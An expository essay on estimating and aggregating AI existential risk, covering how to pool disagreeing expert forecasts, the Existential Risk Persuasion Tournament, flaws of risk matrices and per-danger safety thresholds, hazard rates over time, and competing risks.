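In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict important events, published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. FRI had brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

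The *arithmetic mean* of these two figures, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. The main alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*. The two probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 58, and odds of 1 to 58 correspond to a probability of 1.7%. The choice of average therefore changes the pooled risk by a factor of about six.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the groups is right and the assessor thinks each is equally likely to be right. It also keeps the pooled figures consistent. Suppose A and B could never happen together. The optimist would then put the chance of at least one at 4% and the pessimist at 40%. Averaging gives 22%, which is the sum of the averages for A and B. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.7% for each catastrophe, which adds up to 13.3%, but 14.3% for "A or B", so under this method dividing a risk into smaller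 categories would change the total.

On the other hand, the arithmetic mean is barely affected by how low the low estimates are. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.1%. If the nine say 0.001% instead, a hundred times less, the mean is still 5%. For the same change, the geometric mean of odds falls from 0.2% to 0.003%. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds. But a single estimate of 0% makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other experts say.

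Geometric averaging makes most sense when the experts have mostly the same evidence and their answers differ mainly because of error. If they hold rival theories of what AI will do, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, because a theory that half the panel accepts could be true. FRI's two groups look more like the second case. When the two averages differ as much as they do here, readers also need to see the original estimates.

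### Uncertainty about each step

Experts can also disagree about every step of a longer argument such as Carlsmith's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe requires six steps, and for each step half the experts say 30% and half say 90%. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%.

A computer could instead pick one expert's figure at random for each step, multiply the six figures and repeat this many times. The results would still average 4.7%, but about two thirds of them would be below 2%, and one in 64 would be 53%. High figures cannot make up for low ones, because a step at 30% removes 70% of the remaining probability and a step at 90% restores none of it. The median and the geometric mean of the results are both about 2%.

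If every combination of figures is equally likely to be the right one, the probability of catastrophe is the average, 4.7%, because the average includes the few dangerous combinations. The 2% figure describes a typical combination, so it doesn't show that the overall risk is 2% or that we probably live in a low-risk world. The spread suggests that research on the most disputed steps could show whether the danger is much smaller or much larger than 4.7%.

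The random draws also separate each expert's answers, which may belong together. If half the experts say 30% at every step and the other half say 90% at every step, keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of 26.6%, nearly six times the average from random draws.

A similar effect arises when one person has no idea how likely the failures are. Someone who assigns 50% to each of four failures and multiplies gets 6.25%. But if all four have the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance that all four happen is 20%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which several layers must all fail before AI destroys humanity. He also argues that ignorance about the layers should lead to a higher probability than one might first assign, because of how the layers are related.

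Like Carlsmith's premises, the six steps may leave out some routes to catastrophe. A one in ten chance that these routes bring the risk to 30% would raise the average from 4.7% to 7.2%. Asking more experts about the same steps would not reveal the missing routes.

### A survey of AI risk scenarios

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers to compare several dangers from AI. They approached 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the explanation:

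- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many AI systems that developers accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future;
- AI makes a war between humans worse;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war;
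- something else happens.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. Few respondents thought the dangers were about equally likely, though the medians make them look that way. Almost two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

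The survey also shows why an assessor should not add medians. The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with the wrong goals. Their separate medians add to at most 37.5%, yet when Clarke and colleagues added each respondent's answers for the three, the median total was 50%. This can happen without anybody making a mistake. If three people each give 40% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two, everyone's total is 50%, but the median for each scenario is 5%. An assessor who wants a total should calculate it for each person and then pool the totals.

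A commenter concluded from the medians that different kinds of research were roughly equal in importance. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could reduce several dangers. Better cooperation, for instance, might make both war and uncontrolled AI less likely.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also defined the catastrophe in a way that respondents could read differently. The definition included any catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided. A reader of the LessWrong copy pointed out that this could cover a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if someone had built it. One of the survey's authors replied that they had intended to include such cases but should have said so. Some respondents may therefore have counted the dangers of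 having too little AI while others left them out.

The survey's percentages are conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so they are shares of an unknown total risk. A 10% share implies a risk of 0.5% if the total is estimated at 5%, and 5% if it is estimated at 50%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did ask for unconditional probabilities. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions.

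*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) compares the superforecasters' median forecasts for individual causes with their median forecast for the total, which was a separate question in the tournament.

| Superforecasters' medians for 2100 | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remain) |
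|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| *Sum of these causes* | *7.98%* | *0.47%* |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The ranking depends on how severe the outcome is. Nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction.

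If the list of causes were complete and all the figures came from one consistent forecaster, the total risk could not exceed the sum of the risks from each cause. For extinction, the total is more than twice the sum. Some of the gap may come from causes missing from the list, and some from the use of medians, which need not add up. The pathogen figures also came from a separate survey after the tournament. Or the forecasters may not have checked that their answers were consistent, which is hard to do with fractions of a percent. AI makes up 81% of the extinction risk if one divides by the sum and 38% if one divides by the total, so AI's "share" is ambiguous unless the denominator is given.

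AI experts, whose median estimates for AI were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, were far more worried than superforecasters. For catastrophe from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, the medians are 6% and 1%. The 20% comes from experts in all the fields and the 12% only from the 30 or so who specialise in AI, so subtracting one from the other would not give the risk of catastrophe from everything else.

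The discussion did little to close these gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe was 12% overall and 3% in the top fifth, but the top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may reflect how well they knew one another.

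After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. They had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225% and 2% respectively, without that assumption. Hadshar describes the superforecasters' estimate as having more than quadrupled, but the later question did not specify a cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so it is unclear how much difference assuming AGI made to their estimate.

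### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that both groups had expected AI progress to be much slower than it was. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting hydrogen to become cheap and carbon capture to grow faster than it did.

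Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the subject experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is good evidence for pooling, at least over two or three years.

FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risks, so forecasters' short-term records are little help in deciding whose long-term estimates deserve more weight. The experts' better results on AI progress do not show that their 3% for extinction is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

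How much these errors should change a forecaster's estimate depends on the reasons behind it. In the team discussions that Hadshar summarises, some participants doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Others thought that killing everybody would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places. Rapid progress gives the first group a reason to raise their estimates, but it does little to weaken the second group's argument. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are best read as a record of opinion in 2022.

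### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes and no established theory from which to derive a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base policy on the estimates people have offered. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or to companies using them for private decisions, but they argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm the people and companies that benefit from open models. A government would have to justify the ban to them by citing a speculative risk.

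The tournament gives this argument some support. Well-informed people with strong incentives to persuade one another spent months on the question, and their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight.

The usual reply is that a decision made without a stated probability still implies one. Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting open models would cost $500 billion and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that the government values at a loss of $100 trillion. On expected cost alone, the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. A government that refuses is acting as if the reduction were smaller. Inaction also exposes people to a risk of harm they did not agree to.

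This reply shows that governments cannot avoid taking a position, but it doesn't make the available estimates any more reliable. If the risk is 20%, as FRI's concerned group estimates, the restriction would lower it by 2 percentage points and easily justify its cost. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, the reduction would be 0.012 points, far too small to justify the cost. Pooling the two estimates with the arithmetic mean gives a reduction of 1 point, which favours the restriction, but the geometric mean of odds gives 0.17 points, which does not. If a government published only the pooled figure, its choice of average would determine its policy.

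A government may also decide on grounds other than expected cost, such as a right to publish software, and then its decision implies no particular probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers need not ask for it as a probability. In the example, they could ask whether the restriction would lower the risk by more than 0.5 points, and why. An expert who could not defend any exact figure might still be able to answer.

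## Reducing many assessments to a score, a threshold or a ranking

Ministers and company boards seldom work through a network of conditional probabilities before they decide. Assessors usually give them something shorter, such as a grade, a priority ranking, or a statement that a risk is above or below some limit. All of these formats leave out information, often about how the risks combine.

### Scoring each scenario

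In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels for every scenario they have written, including those they found with the interaction matrix. The likelihood refers to a stated period, such as one year or five. A fixed table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
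|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
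| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assessors can rate severity by deaths, economic damage, lost jobs, environmental damage or social disruption. A permanent loss of control that killed nobody would still belong in the top severity level, because the framework's examples for that level include an AI system that disempowers humanity.

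Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The lowest is for things practically impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. The table has no row for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion. The severity bands get wider as the harm grows. The band starting at 20 deaths covers a factor of 35, and the band starting at 3.5 million covers a factor of more than 140. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because harm from AI can cascade through society. They prefer broad bands because exact probabilities would suggest a precision that nobody has for unprecedented events.

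The framework's workbook groups the scenarios by the aspect of the AI system they start from, and reports the highest risk level in each group. It lists direct harms separately from harms that arise through interactions, and also gives the highest level in the whole assessment. If teams' estimates still differ after they have compared reasons, they use the highest estimate.

The maximum is used because an average could hide the worst pathway. If one scenario scores 9 and nine others score 1, the average is 1.8, which looks harmless.

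Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless warn that a single metric for a whole system "loses critical information about how different risks manifest in society". Their report card therefore also sorts the scenarios by where they could contribute to a breakdown: in society, the economy, the environment, infrastructure, government or public health. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasoning behind every score.

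### What the highest score leaves out

The maximum describes the worst scenario, but the total risk also depends on how many scenarios there are. If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of 1%, the maximum is 1%, while the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%.

The total risk can't be lower than the largest single probability (the lower Fréchet bound), and it equals that probability only if the less likely catastrophes never happen without the most likely one.

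Broad bands can hide this error. A probability of 1% lies on the boundary between two rows of the table. If the assessor uses the higher row, the combined probability of 9.6% falls in the same row, and the maximum happens to give the right score. Ten scenarios at 0.5% each reveal the error. Their combined probability is 4.9%, which is one row higher, so for a harm in the top severity level the score should be 9, but the maximum gives 8.

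The result also depends on how finely the assessors divide the danger. If they split a single 4.9% scenario into ten variants of 0.5%, its score falls from 9 to 8, though the danger is no smaller. With a longer list, scoring errors alone can also raise the maximum. Suppose ten scenarios all belong at level 5, and the assessors have a 20% chance of scoring each one a level too high. The chance that at least one of them gets a 6 is then 89%. We have no reason to expect these two errors to cancel.

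The table of counts is a partial remedy. If it lists ten scenarios in the row from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a reader can work out that the chance of at least one occurring is between 0.1% and 10%. To narrow that range, the reader would need to know whether the scenarios overlap or share a cause.

A score can also stay the same when the risk falls substantially. In the invented example, the pandemic (5%) and the loss of control (10%) both score 9. Ending the race between developers would cut these probabilities to 2% and 4%, and the total risk from 14.3% to 5.9%. Both would still score 9, because the score changes only when the probability falls below 1%. A government that judged its policies by this score would therefore see no benefit from ending the race.

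### How risk matrices reverse the order of two risks

The table of risk levels is a *risk matrix*, a grid that assigns a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity. Organisations use these grids to assess many kinds of risk, from road building to terrorism. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries and "strongly recommended" three of them to AI companies, including risk matrices. They also cautioned that none of the techniques would be sufficient for catastrophic risks.

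The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are frequent enough for the top frequency category. The first leak is rated medium because each spill counts as negligible, and the second is rated high because each spill counts as at least marginal. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

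The same thing can happen in the AI framework's table. Compare two invented risks:

- a 20% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which scores 7;
- a 0.05% chance of a pandemic that kills 400 million, which scores 6.

The accident has an expected toll of 200 deaths and the pandemic 200,000, so the pandemic has the lower score even though its expected toll is a thousand times as large. With values from the middle of the same bands (on a logarithmic scale), the risk that scores 6 still has about eight times the expected deaths of the one that scores 7.

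*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains why some reversals are unavoidable. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, a 10% chance of losing 50 units is the same size as a 50% chance of losing 10. On a graph of probability against severity, all the risks of one size form a curve that slopes downwards. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so the curve cuts through some of them, and each of those cells contains risks both larger and smaller than the ones on the curve.

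Cox proposed three modest conditions that a risk matrix should still meet. Every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. A small increase in probability and severity should not move a risk straight from the bottom rating to the top. Risks of equal size should get equal ratings, at least at the two extremes. With three rows, three columns and three ratings, only one arrangement meets all three conditions. Every cell in the lowest row and the lowest column gets the bottom rating, and only the cell in the highest row and column gets the top one.

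This arrangement would be useless for catastrophes because, if the rows divide probability into equal thirds, a 30% chance of human extinction gets the bottom rating. Rows that each cover a factor of ten, like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, are much better because they distinguish small probabilities, but they still allow reversals like the one above.

Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are the less likely ones. For example, a two-by-two matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1, count scores above 0.5 as high, and rate a risk low if both scores are low, medium if one is high and high if both are. If the probability and severity of every risk on a list add up to 0.75, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, as measured by probability times severity. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated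 low, and its product is 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is rated medium, but its product is only 0.035. Using the ratings to choose the larger of two differently rated risks on this list would always give the wrong answer, whereas tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

Worse outcomes are often rarer, partly because people work hardest to prevent them, so this pattern could be common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for it in Canadian data on twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix did not reverse the order of any of the real infections. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data.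 The matrix was very coarse, though, and its lowest rating covered infections whose calculated risks differed by a factor of 1,000.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix may inform decisions but should not drive them. That seems right for blood transfusions, where the frequencies come from health records and anybody can check the ratings against them. There are no such records of AI catastrophes with which to check whether the matrix has put two risks in the wrong order.

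A matrix also cannot show how risks add up, because nobody can say how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists this among the method's limitations.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

A score affects decisions once someone attaches consequences to it. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that particular risk levels could trigger closer monitoring, mandatory safeguards or a halt to deployment.

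Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks for deciding when their models need stronger protection. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023. Anthropic has since rewritten it, so Kasirzadeh's criticisms may not apply to the current version, but any system of thresholds faces the difficulties she identifies.

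The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each level. A model reached level 3 if it created a substantial risk involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it showed a low-level ability to replicate autonomously. The most dangerous area alone therefore decided the level, as it does when scores are combined by taking the highest.

Setting a separate limit for each risk can reject a model while passing a more dangerous one. Suppose a company sets a limit of 1% each for the risk of catastrophe through biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model with a 0.9% risk in all three areas passes, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is 2.7% if the risks are independent. A model with a 1.1% risk in biology and none elsewhere fails, although its total risk is less than half as large.

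Testing each ability against its own threshold also misses dangers that require two abilities together. A model might fall just short of both the cyber and biology thresholds and still be able to help an amateur steal a laboratory's files and then follow the instructions in them.

A company could add a threshold for the total risk and still keep a separate one for each danger. There is a good argument for keeping the separate thresholds, because a company that crosses the one for biology knows it has to restrict help with biology, whereas it can't tell from a total of 2.7% which safeguard to add.

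The levels are hard to justify. Kasirzadeh asks why a catastrophe should begin at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and warns that companies may argue for whichever figure lets them avoid stricter rules. Krisper describes such arguments in the car industry, where moving a borderline hazard down one grade can halve the work of developing a product.

In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues include setting risk criteria among the steps that still have open problems. They also find that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

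### Several models, each below the threshold

Even if a company set its thresholds perfectly, it would still judge one model at a time. Kasirzadeh points out that a family of models could together exceed a catastrophic risk threshold when each is below it. If ten companies each release a model with a 0.5% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, each model meets a 1% limit. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is 4.9% a year.

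That calculation assumes that the models act separately. Kasirzadeh describes two ways they could do more harm together. Attackers might divide a task among several models that had each passed their safety tests. Or automation might spread through so many parts of society that the damage accumulated without any one system posing a catastrophic threat, as in her "perfect storm".

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Kasirzadeh objects that the word "directly" could exclude important contributing causes, such as an arms race that advanced AI sets off.

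The second half of the definition raises a further problem. Suppose five companies each release a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and the terrorist uses one of them. Without that model, he would have used another, so on a strict reading none of the five caused the catastrophe. Each model's share is therefore zero, even though the attack would have been impossible if none of the five had been released. By contrast, when several causes are each necessary, as with the race and the stolen model, their shares add up to more than 100%.

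Kasirzadeh suggests developing simulators that predict how models will behave when they interact. She does not think anyone should rely on simulations alone, because their results would be hard to apply to the real world. She also favours thresholds with a larger margin for error at higher safety levels.

A regulator could instead set a limit on the total risk and divide it among developers. If the limit were 1% a year and there were ten developers, each could have 0.1%. The total risk can't exceed the sum of the developers' risks, so the limit would hold however the models' risks depended on one another, as long as every catastrophe that several models caused together counted against at least one developer. But nobody can verify a risk of 0.1% for a kind of event that has never happened, and each new developer would reduce the others' shares. The method also doesn't work with thresholds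 defined by a model's abilities, because they don't provide probabilities to add up.

### Rankings and loss curves

A ranking contains even less information than a score because it keeps the order of the risks but not their sizes. A ranking of the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk would put AI ahead of nuclear weapons, but would not show that the estimate for AI was five times as high. A ranking is also not always a good guide to spending. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) explains that working down a priority list can conflict with choosing the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated.

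Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges, simulation and a *loss exceedance curve*, which gives the chance of losing at least a given amount. In the invented example, where the pandemic causes 100 units of harm and the loss of control causes 300, the curve has only three steps.

| Invented figures | With a 50% chance of a race | With the race ended |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least 100 units | 14.3% | 5.9% |
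| Chance of losing at least 300 units | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of losing 400 units | 0.68% | 0.08% |

The benefit of ending the race, which wasn't visible in the scores of 9, is now obvious. The table also shows that the chance of both catastrophes falls by much more than the chance of at least one. However, somebody has to express both catastrophes in the same unit, and the curve alone doesn't show what causes the losses or which catastrophe to prevent.

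It also requires probabilities, which experts dispute, though an assessor can draw a separate curve for each expert instead of averaging them.

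## Keeping estimates current as risks change

The invented example has so far covered a single period of unspecified length, with a 5% chance of the pandemic (A) and a 10% chance of the loss of control (B). Keeping such estimates current requires knowing how the risk is spread over time, because a risk that stays the same every year needs different treatment from one that is growing or will soon end.

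### Hazard rates and cumulative probability

The *hazard rate* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe over several years is the product of the chances of avoiding one in each year. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, that chance is 99% over one year, 98.01% over two and 36.6% over a hundred. The cumulative probability of a catastrophe over a century is 63.4%, not the 100% that adding the yearly rates would give.

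Estimates of "10% this century" and "10% in the next five years" can't be compared without knowing how the hazard rate changes over time. If the rate is constant, the first means about 0.105% a year and the second about 2.1%, twenty times as much. Over a century, the higher rate would make a catastrophe 88% likely, while the lower rate gives only 0.5% over five years. But the two forecasters might agree completely if the first thinks that all of this century's danger falls in the next five years.

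The probability in a forecast with a fixed end date also falls as the date approaches. If the risk of a catastrophe is 10% over five years at a constant rate, then after two years without one, the risk over the remaining three is 6.1%, even though the annual risk has not changed.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a continuous version of the same calculation. If X is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time, the chance of survival is e^(−X). A rate of 2% a year for fifty years gives an area of 1 and a survival chance of 37%. They call the area "cumulative risk", although it isn't a probability and can exceed 1.

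Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the area under the hazard rate curve is finite. A constant hazard rate, however small, makes an eventual catastrophe certain. If the risk were 10% this century and halved every century after that, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 81%.

### Lasting risks and transition risks

Nick Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which last as long as some condition lasts, from *step risks*, which come from moving from one condition to another and which many writers call transition risks. The danger from asteroids is a state risk that accumulates until people can deflect them. The first time people hand an important function to AI systems more capable than their supervisors may be a transition risk. Its size depends much more on how well people prepare than on how many years pass beforehand.

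Treating a transition risk as a lasting one can produce a large error. Suppose a transition has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. The risk is then about 1% a year for a decade and zero afterwards. Someone who extended the 1% over a century would report a total risk of 63%, when the correct figure is 10%.

The distinction also affects whether faster technological progress lowers the total risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, so it lowers the total risk, or leaves it unchanged if catastrophe was already certain. Stopping progress at a level with any risk would make an eventual catastrophe certain. Transition risks can differ, because if each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster,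 doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only abandoning some of them would lower it.

The first result depends on all technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve at their own fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates. The acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero.

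Some transitions leave a lasting risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did. AI could do the same, since a safe first release would not guarantee that later systems would be safe. It helps to record the risk from the transition separately from the yearly risk that follows. With invented figures, if the transition carries a 6% risk of losing control and each later year carries 0.1%, the later risk adds up to 4.9% over fifty years, almost as much as the risk from the transition.

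A transition can also end a lasting risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". No one can decide whether to delay such an operation using a single yearly rate that combines the risk of the surgery with the risk of the condition.

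### A ranking that depends on the period

Now suppose A stays at 1% a year, while B starts at 0.2% and doubles every year as AI systems improve. The table treats each risk separately.

| Invented figures | A, this year | B, this year | A, since the start | B, since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Year 2 | 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Year 3 | 1% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
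| Year 4 | 1% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Year 5 | 1% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% |

B overtakes A in yearly risk in year 4 and in cumulative risk in year 5. Officials using the same model at the start could therefore rank the two risks differently, depending on how far ahead they plan. An official with a one-year budget would rate A five times as high as B. One with a four-year plan would still put A first, and one with a five-year plan would put B first.

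Someone making a new plan at the start of year 4 should ignore the last two columns, because they include three years that have already passed. From then on, B is the larger risk over any period, as long as B does not fall again.

If the official had assumed that B would stay at 0.2% a year, the five-year estimate would have been 1% instead of 6.1%. The speed of growth matters as much as the starting point. If B doubled every two years instead of every year, its yearly risk would overtake A's in year 6 and its cumulative risk would overtake A's in year 9. Yearly doubling can't continue for long, because B's yearly probability would exceed 100% in year 10. Anyone who extrapolates a growing risk has to say when the growth will slow, usually with little evidence.

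### When one catastrophe prevents another

The table ignores the possibility that one catastrophe happens first and makes the other impossible. Statisticians call such risks *competing risks*. A patient who dies of a heart attack can't die of cancer, so better treatment for heart disease can increase deaths from cancer even when cancer has become no more dangerous.

The pandemic in the invented example would leave most people alive, and they could still lose control of AI. Suppose instead that a worse pandemic has a 20% chance of killing everyone in the next decade. If humanity survives that decade, it has a 30% chance of permanently losing control of AI in the following one. The overall chance of losing control is then 80% of 30%, or 24%, and the total risk of either catastrophe is 44%.

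A vaccine that made the pandemic impossible would cut the total risk by 14 percentage points, to 30%. The fall is smaller than the pandemic's 20% probability because in some cases where the vaccine prevented the pandemic, humanity would later lose control of AI. The probability of losing control would rise from 24% to 30% without AI having become any more dangerous. Two forecasters with the same beliefs might report 24% and 30%, so an assessor should ask whether a figure assumes that humanity survives long enough to face the risk. If the pandemic came first, nobody could check the 30% estimate.

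### Thorstad's argument about later risk

Over many centuries, competing risks could greatly reduce the long-run benefit of preventing a catastrophe now. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is very high should therefore value reducing it less, unless they also expect it to fall sharply later.

The basic version of the argument assumes that every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction, and that people today can change only this century's risk. If the risk is 20% a century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of expected value, including this one. Halving this century's risk to 10% raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, so it is worth half a century. If the risk is 2% a century, survival is worth fifty centuries, but halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival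 by only one percentage point, so it is also worth half a century. The two results are equal because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the expected future that prevention protects.

Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, as well as this one, would be worth only five ninths of a century if the risk is 20%. The value is higher under the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that the danger is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% under different versions of the hypothesis, measured in centuries of human existence at their present value.

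| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Great long-run value therefore requires both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown either to be likely. If new technology causes today's danger, more powerful technology might make it worse. He finds few details of how the greater wisdom some writers hope for would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. He estimates that even under a single world government, existential risk would matter at most twenty times as much to those in charge as it does to the largest countries now.

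Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a long future is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, but reply that economic growth gives a reason to expect this. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. In the model, technology raises the hazard rate, and people can lower it by giving up some consumption. Suppose people consume all they can, and new technology then doubles both the amount they could consume and the hazard rate. If they cut back to 60% of what they could now consume, and the hazard rate is proportional to the square of that share, it ends up 28% lower than before the new technology, while they still consume 20% more.

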